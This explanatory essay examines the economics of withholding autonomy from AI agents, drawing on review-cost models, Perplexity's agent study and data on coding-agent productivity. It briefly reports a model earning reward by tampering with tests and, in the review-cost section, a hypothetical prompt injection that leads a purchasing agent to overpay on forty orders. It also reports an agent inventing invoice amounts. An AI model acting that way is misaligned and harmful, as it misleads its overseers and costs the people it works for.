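# Commercial pressure to give AI agents more autonomy, and what it costs to withhold it

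## What it means to withhold autonomy, and how the cost is counted

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. A coding agent, for example, opens a program's files, edits them, runs the result and reads the error messages, and may repeat this dozens of times before reporting back. The companies that build agents, and the people who use them, decide how much autonomy to withhold by choosing which actions need a person's approval. Each approval takes somebody's time, so a product that asks for fewer is cheaper to use, and a developer who insists on more may lose business to one who doesn't. But unapproved actions also go wrong, sometimes expensively, so the decision involves safety as well as cost.

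### Agents, autonomy and two kinds of limit

Definitions of "agent" vary. A workable one, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. (Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells a coding agent, Claude Code.) Autonomy is how much an agent does and decides without a person approving or directing each step. Anthropic treats it as a feature of a whole deployment, which depends on how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. The same model can therefore have much more autonomy in one setting than in another.

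Feng, McDonald and Zhang consider autonomy from the designer's side in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They consider even a highly capable agent to have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They rank agents by the user's role, from operator (the user runs the work and calls on the agent for help) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on the range of tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but has only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy.

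A limit on use restricts what a finished model may do. In early 2026, for example, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action by hand. A company can also block a tool, such as by letting a coding agent edit a program but giving it no way to publish the result.

A limit on training restricts what a developer rewards a model for as it learns. The developer of a coding agent, for example, might reward only single steps that a human grader finds sensible, and not reward the agent for finishing long jobs. The finished agent could still run all night without asking anyone anything, but the developer would give up whatever skill the missing reward would have taught.

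The reward in question usually comes from outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grade depends only on the end result. A coding model might start from a program with a failing test, take fifty steps, and earn one point if the test passes and none if it fails. Nobody has to know in advance which steps are right, so the method can produce skills that no person demonstrated. The hazard is that a model can earn the same point by tampering with the test.

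Work with an AI can also be divided into assisted and delegated work. In assisted work, a person and an AI go back and forth, and the person carries out or checks each step. In delegated work, the person sets the goal, hands over the task and checks the result. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between augmentation and automation in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They count a conversation as augmentation if the user is learning about a topic, refining something jointly with Claude or asking for feedback on their own work. Automation covers "directive" conversations, in which Claude completes a task with minimal back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task and supplies corrections as needed. Anthropic kept these five types in the March 2026 edition of the index, *Learning curves*.

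The June edition of Anthropic's index (2026) found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and Cowork products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. But a person who delegates a whole task in one prompt may still give the agent little autonomy if they then spend hours approving its actions.

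### Gwern's two arguments

The idea of getting the benefits of AI without letting it act predates current agents. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described what he called tool AI, using Google Maps as an example. The software scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate these two steps and leave the second to people.

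The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such a restriction would not survive competition, for two separate reasons.

One reason to give agents more autonomy is economic. Buyers want a task done, and advice is only a substitute; people use a route planner because they want to be at their destination. Keeping a human in the loop also slows the process down. By Amdahl's law, if the human step takes a share s of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the whole process more than 1/s times faster. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However good the program becomes, trading will never go more than twice as fast. The human share of the time also grows as the AI gets faster. If an agent works for 50 minutes and a person then checks for 10, the check takes a sixth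 of the total time; once the agent needs only 5 minutes, the check takes two thirds. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

The other argument is that a system can learn more by acting. A system confined to a fixed set of examples learns only what they contain, and examples gathered from experts leave out the bad situations that experts avoid. A system that acts can discover what the examples leave out. Gwern imagines a robot arm learning to grip from a record of random movements. The record would contain almost no successful grips to learn from, whereas an arm that tries its best guess and adjusts would improve with each round. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is a real example. It reached the level of a professional by learning to predict the moves in a collection of human games, then surpassed every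 human player by playing against itself, with victory as the reward.

The economic and learning arguments apply to different limits. The economic argument counts against limits on use, because required approvals slow a coding agent down and make it less attractive to buyers, though they don't reduce its skills. The learning argument counts against limits on training, because a model that never earned a reward for finishing a long task may be worse at long tasks. The tool AI that Gwern argued against had both limits, since it learned only from fixed data and took no actions. Developers can now impose one without the other, for example by training a model on outcomes without restriction and then requiring it to ask permission before it acts.

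The economic argument is the stronger of the two because it requires little more than impatient customers and a competitor. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as a dissent, argues that narrow tools will win in the market anyway. The learning argument relies on game-playing programs and neural-network research from the 2010s. It fits large language models less well, since they get most of their knowledge from predicting existing text and are trained on outcome rewards only later. How much is lost by limiting training depends on how much that later stage adds. Gwern also concedes that GPT-3, which learned by prediction alone, could imitate an agent surprisingly well, so a limit on training doesn't guarantee a passive tool.

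*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that laboratories build current models into agents because users want them, and that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its engineers intended that. If so, a developer who relies only on limits on use is restraining a model whose training pushed it toward acting as an agent.

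### Four costs of withholding autonomy

Suppose a coding agent asks for forty approvals while moving a program to a new version of a library. Each approval takes an engineer thirty seconds, and the engineer's time costs 90 dollars an hour, including overheads.

Human review time is the easiest cost to count. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) computes it as the minutes spent reviewing, times the labour cost of the occupation, times an overhead factor. Here that comes to 75 cents an approval and 30 dollars for the job. The total also depends on where the checks fall. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can carry out in an unbroken chain. A person verifies only the output of the last step, so the cost of checking doesn't grow with the length of the chain. Their example is a data scientist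 who has AI build an analysis and draft a report from it. Verifying the report takes the same effort whether AI did both steps or only the drafting, while a human checkpoint between the steps adds a second check. But a longer chain is less likely to succeed as a whole. If ten steps each work 95 percent of the time, all ten work only about 60 percent of the time.

Time spent waiting for a reviewer is separate from time spent on the review, and it can be much longer. If the engineer goes into a two-hour meeting just before the twelfth approval, the review still takes thirty seconds, but the job finishes two hours later. Reviewers are also scarce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a firm's capacity for review does not grow just because its agents can produce more patches, so requests queue.

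Withholding autonomy also means that some tasks are never attempted. If a library update is worth 20 dollars to a firm and supervising the agent costs 30, the firm won't request the update, and no record will show the loss. Engineers may also keep doing repetitive work by hand that an agent could safely do, a waste that *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) calls under-delegation. These losses can only be estimated indirectly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, partly because the longest stretches of unsupervised work in Claude Code had lengthened steadily rather than jumping with each new model. This evidence is suggestive, but Anthropic sells these agents, and more ambitious users or a better product would produce the same steady rise.

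The last cost is customers lost to rivals, which the developer bears only when some competitor doesn't impose the same limit. Users bear the other costs, which are review time, waiting and abandoned tasks, and these would remain even if every developer imposed the limit. Lost customers are mostly a transfer within the industry, since their subscriptions go to another company, but they may be the only cost that appears in the accounts of a developer deciding alone.

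### Setting review against harm

The benefits of autonomy must be weighed against the expected harm of actions that nobody reviews. That harm is small for most single actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents, and judged only 0.8 percent of the actions irreversible. But small harms add up when an agent repeats an error. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees an order. A vendor plants text in its catalogue page telling readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order. If all forty of the agent's orders are at the spending limit, they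 waste about 333,000 rupees.

The same book, published as a preprint in October 2026, puts the trade-off into a formula. Let a be the share of actions left unreviewed, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and b the rate at which errors propagate through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = (1 − a)c + ah(1 + ba).

The first term is the cost of review. The second is harm, and its factor (1 + ba) makes each unreviewed action more dangerous as their number grows. Setting the slope of T to zero gives −c + h + 2bha = 0, so T is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2bh), provided this value lies between 0 and 1. If errors don't propagate, b is zero, and T is lowest when everything is reviewed if h exceeds c, and when nothing is reviewed otherwise.

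Take c = 1, h = 0.3 and b = 1.5. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, at a cost of about 0.73 per action. Reviewing everything costs 1.00 and reviewing nothing costs 0.75. Other values of h, with c and b unchanged, give quite different advice:

| Harm per unreviewed action (h) | Cheapest share left unreviewed | Cost at that share | Cost of reviewing everything | Cost of reviewing nothing |
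|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

In the 0.3 row, a firm that drops review altogether pays only 0.02 more than the minimum, while a firm that reviews everything pays 0.27 more. Where actions are fairly harmless, then, too much caution is the expensive mistake. At 0.8 it is the other way round, and steeply so. (Darapaneni and colleagues write that full autonomy does not pay even when harm is below review cost. The first row is an exception, and with these values so is any h of 0.25 or less.)

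The formula has no harm term for reviewed actions, so it assumes that review catches all harm. Real reviewers miss things, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that skimming is a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. If reviewers catch only half the harm, each reviewed action costs 1.15 instead of 1, and the lowest-cost share of actions to leave unreviewed rises from 0.78 to 0.94. On this accounting, poor review is a reason to review fewer actions or to review them better.

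The formula also leaves out three of the four costs. When h is 0.3, adding 0.2 to the cost of each review to account for waiting makes it optimal to review nothing. If half the harm falls on outsiders whom the firm never compensates, the firm will act as though h were 0.15 and stop reviewing, although it should check about a fifth of all actions when all the harm is counted.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose that a firm set a separate level of autonomy for each class of action, with none where the law requires a human decision. They say nobody has estimated the parameters, and suggest starting by logging an agent's actions for a week, marking each as reviewed or not and as correct or harmful, and calculating h, c and b from the log.

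## Perplexity's answer engine and its agent on the same tasks

Perplexity, best known for AI-powered web search, sells both an assistant and an agent. The assistant, Perplexity Search, looks things up and writes an answer. The agent, Perplexity Computer, released on 25 February 2026, can also run code, create files, operate websites and send requests to other software. Some customers gave the same request to both products. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) used these duplicate requests to estimate how much time and money people save by handing a task to an agent.

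### Ten thousand matched requests

The study covers 27 February to 27 May 2026, roughly Computer's first three months. People tend to give harder work to an agent than to a search engine, so a simple comparison of the two products would confuse the effect of the tool with that of the task. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled 100,000 people who had used both and compared the opening messages of their sessions. (A session is a series of related messages, treated as one task.) Software converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers kept pairs from the same person that scored above 0.99 for similarity, where identical texts score 1, which allowed for little more than differences in punctuation. They then sampled 10,000 of these pairs, which came from 8,357 people.

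They also required Computer to have used at least one execution tool in the session, for example to run code or write a file. This excluded sessions in which the agent only searched and answered, as Search does.

Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. A minority of long jobs raised these averages, and the medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. The average Computer session included 5.3 messages from the user, about one for every five minutes of work, so the agent did not work for 26 minutes without user input. Running time measures how much the agent does alone, but it isn't a benefit in itself, because a slower agent would have a longer running time.

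Users seemed happier with the agent. Yang and colleagues scored each response by what the user did next, such as repeating the request or correcting a mistake. Users showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3 percent of Computer's responses and 2.9 percent of Search's. Including mild signs of dissatisfaction, the rates were 10.8 and 16.6 percent. PPC Land, a marketing news site, objects that a user who accepts polished but flawed work counts as satisfied. The measure also misses anyone who gave up after a single bad answer, because a response can be scored only if the user sends another message.

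### How the study estimated the savings

Yang and colleagues estimate that the average matched task takes a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, or 87 percent less time, and that it costs 94 percent less. They did not time people doing the tasks, and Jeremy Yang, the lead author, wrote in a newsletter post about the study that they "do not directly observe how long a task would take a human".

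Yang and colleagues estimated how long a person using Search would take by assigning a human time to each action in Computer's record. A terminal command counts as 5 minutes, a new file as 15, an edit to a file as 10 and a click in a web application as half a minute. Searching and reading count as zero, because Search does those too. Six commands, two new files and one edit therefore come to 70 minutes. Computer's 36 minutes are 26 minutes of running time plus a flat 10 minutes for the user to write the request and review the output. By this estimate, the person's own time falls from 269 minutes to 10. They priced that time at average US wages of $25 to $67 an hour, depending on the field, and added $4 to $10 per task for Computer's models.

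There are several reasons to think this exaggerates the saving. One is that agents work differently from people. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 human workers and four agents on 16 office and engineering tasks. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including visual design, where people used ordinary applications. They also installed software packages and checked that their own files existed. When Computer runs a command to do something like this, the command adds five minutes to the estimate of how long a person would take, even though a person might not have needed that step.

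The sessions also differed in length. Both began with the same message, but users sent an average of 5.3 messages to Computer and only 2.8 to Search, and some of the later messages asked for additional work. The human estimate includes every action in the Computer session, so it may include work that the user never requested from Search. The 10 minutes of oversight also have to cover all 5.3 messages, which leaves less than two minutes per message to write it, read the result and check it.

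Yang and colleagues also gave a language model the text of each request and asked how long a skilled person with Search would need. Its average estimate was 227 minutes. This is close to the first method's estimate, which is reassuring because the second method doesn't depend on the agent's steps. The two methods agree less on programming, where Computer is 12 times as fast by the first method and only 5.4 times by the second. The researchers also interviewed 25 active users, whose own estimates gave a median speedup of about 25 times, but people who keep using a product are likely to be the ones it helps most.

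The finding that Computer is cheaper on average is still fairly safe. It would fail only if the assumed human times were 16 times too long, or if oversight took 260 minutes instead of 10. The size of the saving is much less certain, and Yang and colleagues call their magnitudes approximate.

### The number of steps at which delegating pays

The study treats each way of working as a fixed cost plus a cost per step. Delegating to an agent has a high fixed cost, because the user has to specify the whole job and check the result, but each additional step is cheap. With Search it is easy to ask the question, and then the person has to carry out the steps. For a task of s steps, the costs are

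Search: f_S + m_S·s

Computer: f_C + m_C·s

where f is the fixed cost and m the cost per step. The two are equal at

s* = (f_C − f_S) / (m_S − m_C),

and Computer is cheaper for anything longer.

Yang and colleagues put the cost per step at 2.05 dollars with Search and 0.16 dollars with Computer, counting each of Computer's tool calls as a step. They don't price the fixed costs. They show only that users typed more in Computer sessions, a median of 652 characters against 448. But the 10 minutes of oversight can stand in for the difference. At 46 dollars an hour, the study's wage for business tasks, 10 minutes cost 7.67 dollars, so

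s* = 7.67 / (2.05 − 0.16) ≈ 4.1.

Computer is then cheaper from the fifth step onwards. Across the study's range of wages, the break-even point is between about 2 and 6 steps. The average matched session was far longer, at around 100 steps (269 minutes divided by the study's figure of 2.66 minutes per step).

The study tests its assumptions about human time and oversight one at a time. Changing both together makes more difference, as these break-even points at 46 dollars an hour show:

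| Oversight per task | Steps to break even, human times as assumed | Steps to break even, human times a fifth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 | 31 |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 92 |
| 60 minutes | 24 | 184 |

If oversight took an hour and the human times were a fifth as long, the average session of 100 steps would be cheaper with Search. The last column is probably somewhat too high, because the $0.16 per step seems to include some oversight already. At that rate, 100 steps cost $16, more than the roughly $13 that the 94 percent saving implies for a whole Computer task. Individual steps also differ from the average. A task made up entirely of web searches has no break-even point, because those steps cost the Search user nothing.

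An hour of oversight is plausible for professional work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic job tasks, includes an estimate of savings in which an expert reviews each output, asks for another if it is unsatisfactory, and does the work by hand if none is good enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that OpenAI announced models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but the figure for GPT-5 after review and rework was 1.12 to 1.39 times. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a better one would need less rework. But Lijo calculates that review time alone would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times, even if every output had been perfect. If the same limit applied to Perplexity's tasks, review would take about 75 minutes rather than 10, and the time saved would be at most 72 percent, which is still a lot.

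*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports a gap of similar size. Agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes on audit tasks that would take an auditor an estimated 2 to 12 hours. The paper does not claim that this saves time in practice, since the estimates leave out senior review and the correction of errors.

### Who is in the sample, and who did the measuring

Matching controls for the request, but not for why a user sent it twice. Some users may have tried Search, found the answer inadequate and turned to Computer. In that case the pairs contain too many tasks that suit an agent, and this selection accounts for part of the gap in dissatisfaction. Requiring that Computer used an execution tool adds to the bias, because it drops the requests on which the agent did nothing that Search couldn't do.

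Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample is heavy on power users and paying subscribers. Computer was initially available only on Perplexity's most expensive plan, which cost 200 dollars a month according to heise online's *Perplexity AI*. They suggest that the gains are probably larger on Computer tasks with no close match in Search, since these tend to be more complex. This is plausible for the time spent doing the work, but complex work usually takes longer to check too.

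Three of the four authors work for Perplexity, and the fourth, Yang, is at Harvard. PPC Land considers the matching sound but notes that the study compares only Perplexity's own products, so it can't show how the agent compares with a rival's. The company also had a large commercial interest in the result. PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Shift to AI Agents Boosts Revenue 50%*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Perplexity's annualized revenue exceeded 450 million dollars in March 2026, after rising 50 percent in one month.

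Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, were not selling an agent, and they did time real people. On tasks that both the people and the agents completed, the agents took 88.3 percent less time. This is close to Perplexity's 87 percent, but it doesn't include time for human oversight. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the humans'. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. These were 2025 agents, so the error rates are out of date, but there is less reason to doubt the speed.

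PPC Land also cites a finding that people who used AI to automate whole tasks worked 17.7 percent more slowly. This evidence is weak because only about a quarter of the 48 recorded workflows involved AI, and only a quarter of those used it for whole tasks, which leaves roughly three workflows.

To judge how much undetected errors matter, Lijo proposes dividing the time saved per task by the additional errors per task. The result is the most time an error can waste before the tool stops being worth using. If Computer saves a worker 259 minutes per task and lets through one more flawed result in every ten tasks, it is worth using unless a flaw takes more than 2,590 minutes, or 43 hours, to put right. If the human times are really a fifth as long, the saving is 44 minutes and the threshold drops to about 7 hours, and a wrong figure in a contract could easily do more harm than the loss of 7 hours'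 work.

### Tasks that people had not sent to Search

Some of the benefit may come from work that nobody would otherwise have done. Yang and colleagues took one Computer request and one Search request from each of 5,000 people, and had a language model label them using the US Department of Labor's list of 18,796 job-specific tasks. They found that 23 percent of the Computer requests included at least one task that appeared in none of the Search requests. Typical examples were building software, writing manuals and making charts from data.

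The 23 percent figure depends heavily on how finely one divides up work. With a coarser list of 2,087 activities the share falls to 5 percent, and with 332 it is below 1 percent. The figure also compares Computer requests with a sample of 5,000 Search requests, not with everything those people had ever searched for. Because the list of tasks is nearly four times as long as either sample, many tasks would appear in one sample but not the other by chance. Even so, people probably did attempt new things with Computer.

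### How much of the gain comes from less supervision

Search and Computer differ in much more than how often a person steps in. Goldman (2026) reported in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* that Computer, at launch, divided its work among 19 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 coordinating them. Computer also has tools that Search lacks. For example, Search can't run terminal commands, so its users have none to approve. The study therefore estimates what people gain when an AI system can act at all, rather than what they gain when it acts without approval.

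Computer showed at least one approval prompt in 24.2 percent of the matched sessions and paused for some kind of user input in 38 percent. Users stopped the agent on their own initiative in only 3.7 percent of sessions, about the same as for Search. Yang and colleagues take the low rate as a sign of trust, but it could also mean that users had gone off to do something else.

If a user had to approve each of the 100 steps in an average session, at 30 seconds a time, approvals would take roughly 50 minutes. With the 10 minutes of oversight, the person would spend an hour on the task instead of 269 minutes by hand, and would still keep about 80 percent of the time the agent saves. This estimate leaves out time spent waiting between approvals, but it also counts searches, which hardly need approving. If the task would really take only a fifth as long by hand, or 54 minutes, using the agent with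 these approvals would be slower. A direct test would give two groups of users the same agent, with the same models and tools, and require only one group to approve its actions.

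## Coding agents and the human steps that follow them

Software development is a good setting for measuring how much of an agent's productivity gain remains after the human steps that follow, because each stage leaves a dated record. Developers save code in batches called commits, then open a pull request, which is a set of changes for colleagues to review before merging it into the project. Periodically, they publish a release for users. Agents now do much of the work in the early stages, but people still do most of it in the later ones. An agent that triples the amount of code written may therefore increase the amount of software that users receive by much less.

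### Merged code at companies using Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by comparing 24 organisations that used it with eight similar ones that didn't. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), organisations with Cursor's agent as their default merged 39 percent more pull requests than the others. Merged code has at least passed whatever review an organisation requires, so counting merged pull requests is a more demanding measure than counting lines written.

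Quality did not visibly suffer. Sarkar found no significant short-run rise in reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, and the share of bug fixes fell. But the comparison group was small, with only eight organisations, and counting reverts only catches problems that someone notices soon.

Nearly two thirds of the first messages to the agent asked it to write code. More experienced developers were more likely to ask for an explanation or a plan. Sarkar suggests that agents may be shifting the job from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents". If so, an organisation whose agents write more code also needs its experienced people to spend more time evaluating that code.

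### Three grades of autonomy, from lines to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain past merging, to releases and app downloads. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, with Microsoft's records of who used its Copilot tools. (Demirer also worked on the model of chained tasks in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*.)

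The tools fall into three levels of autonomy. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent (the paper's term is "sync") edits files and runs tests while the developer watches and approves its changes. An unsupervised agent ("async") works alone on an assigned task on a remote machine, then submits a pull request.

Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool and who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Going back a year avoids a comparison with people who were using AI privately. They then measured how far each adopter's weekly output had risen after 21 to 30 weeks, relative to that person's own earlier average and to the paired developer:

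| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agent | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

The last column counts only what the unsupervised agents submitted. People who adopted an unsupervised agent also used supervised agents about five times as much as before, and the supervised column includes that work.

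The columns add up to the paper's headline result, a rise of 180 percent in commits, 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. These totals somewhat overstate how much the gain shrinks between commits and releases, because unsupervised agents contribute to the commits but have no estimate for releases. They can't publish a release themselves, and their share in a developer's releases is hard to isolate. For autocomplete and supervised agents alone, the gain still falls from 145 percent in commits to 30 percent in releases.

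Most of the agents' gain in commits came while a person was supervising them. Unsupervised work contributed 34 of the combined 143 percentage points that the two kinds of agent added. It contributed more than half of the gain in pull requests, but opening a pull request is easier than getting it accepted. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a 64 percent chance that a project merges a pull request from Cursor's agent. Many vendors' figures, including Anthropic's 25 percent increase, don't measure anything past pull requests.

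These figures average individual percentages, so a casual contributor counts as much as a full-time engineer. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises by only 11 percent. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and 62 percent in the most active. Developers may also adopt tools just when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. So the timing of adoption could explain some of the agents' effect, but not most of it.

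The release figures are the least reliable. They cover only developers who had published releases before, and they range from 29 percent for Claude Code to roughly zero for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex. The agent adoptions also all date from 2025. Among Claude Code's earliest users, the effect on commits jumped when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November, and models have improved a great deal since.

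### How a large gain shrinks

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a sequence of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with fresh effort, such as the effort of checking files and fitting them together into a pull request. Suppose AI multiplies the work arriving at a stage by A, and the human effort there stays the same. The stage's own output then grows by a factor

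G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how strongly output depends on the arriving work. At 0.75, one percent more code initially yields 0.75 percent more output. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra AI output can take the place of human effort. When σ is above 1, enough code can make up for a shortage of review. When it is close to zero, the stage needs both in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs frames and wheels, and extra code just piles up.

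The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. Then ρ is −3, and the formula becomes

G = (0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 43 percent, ten times the code raises it by 58.6 percent, and an unlimited amount raises it by 58.7 percent. Almost all the benefit comes from the first increases in code, after which human effort limits output.

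The gain shrinks again at each later stage. If AI multiplies lines of code by ten and does nothing else, files rise by 59 percent, commits by 32 percent, pull requests by 20 percent, projects by 14 percent and releases by 9 percent. With these parameters, faster code-writing alone could raise releases by at most about 9.5 percent. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 percent, so the agents must also have helped people with the later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

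Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and say they don't regard it as identifying the real production function. They fit two parameters to five data points and assume that both are the same at every stage. They also hold human effort fixed, although a developer who spends less time typing could spend more time on review. Line counts are also a weak starting point, since agents write wordier code than people do. But the gain also shrinks between commits and releases, where wordiness matters less.

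### Speed now and complexity later

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied whole projects instead of individual developers. They matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the adopters with the change in the other projects over the same period, so that trends common to both cancel out.

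In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain was gone after two months, but warnings from software that scans code for likely faults remained 30 percent higher, and the code's complexity remained 41 percent higher. A second statistical model linked accumulated warnings and complexity to slower development later in a project.

This makes Sarkar's result on reverts less reassuring. Nobody has a reason to revert a tangled change that works, but it causes problems months later, when someone has to modify it. Skipping careful review may therefore add to the human work later.

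Demirer and colleagues found gains that lasted at least 30 weeks, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that gains vanish in two months. One likely reason is that the tools differed. Many of the projects that He and colleagues studied adopted Cursor before its agent became the default mode in February 2025, though the study's main results hold for both early and late adopters. The projects were also small, with a median of three contributors, and few would have had a separate reviewer. The finding that speed gains fade is probably out of date for current agents, but the mechanism, in which poorly checked code slows later work, depends less on any one model.

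### Developers who would not work without AI

A randomised trial would avoid many of these problems, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to run two. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

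Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why a second trial, begun in August 2025, could not give a reliable update. Developers increasingly refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he was randomly assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

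People who ran several agents at once also could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy.

In METR's (2026) raw figures, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing.

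People who turn down paid work rather than go without a tool value it highly, and their refusal is better evidence of this than an opinion in a questionnaire. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users that May, respondents said that AI had doubled the value of their work, up from 1.3 times a year earlier, but METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been, gave the lowest figures of any group. However, the developers in the trial were choosing only between AI and no AI, so the trial doesn't show how many would have refused to work with an agent that asks permission before it acts.

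### Review gets slower and stricter

The best newer evidence comes from companies' internal records. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms up to March 2026 and compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. They did not complete significantly more items on their task lists, which count as complete only once the code is in use, and the data rule out an increase above 12 percent.

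Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that pull requests were up by 35.7 percent and completed items by 13.7 percent, a borderline statistically significant result. That is above the ceiling in the August version. More finished work may have started to get through, although the set of firms also changed and now numbers 655.

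Review accounted for much of the difference. The time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56 percent. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviewers spent longer on them and left 39 percent more comments. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 23 percent, while labour spent on review rose by 43 percent. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

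Woodruff, a software developer, had written earlier the same week that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without reading it. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He still suspects that firms paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, and notes that the paper has no data on outages.

Open-source projects have also become more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the rate at which projects merged agents' pull requests with no visible review fell from over 50 percent in 2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, close to the rate for human contributors. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between 2 and 3 hours. But a visible review on GitHub doesn't show how closely anyone read the code.

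Familiarity with an agent may make reviewers more likely to accept its work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs run faster. Projects accepted 37 percent of these attempts when they had never seen the agent before, and 70 percent once they had merged at least 20 of its earlier pull requests. For Copilot's agent, the fixes that people merged without comment were similar in description length and size of change to those they rejected without comment, but the merged fixes came from projects with a much longer record of merging its work. Reviewers may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may have begun checking its work less carefully. Projects where agents do well will also keep using them, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's behaviour changed.

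### What the bottleneck does to the pressure for autonomy

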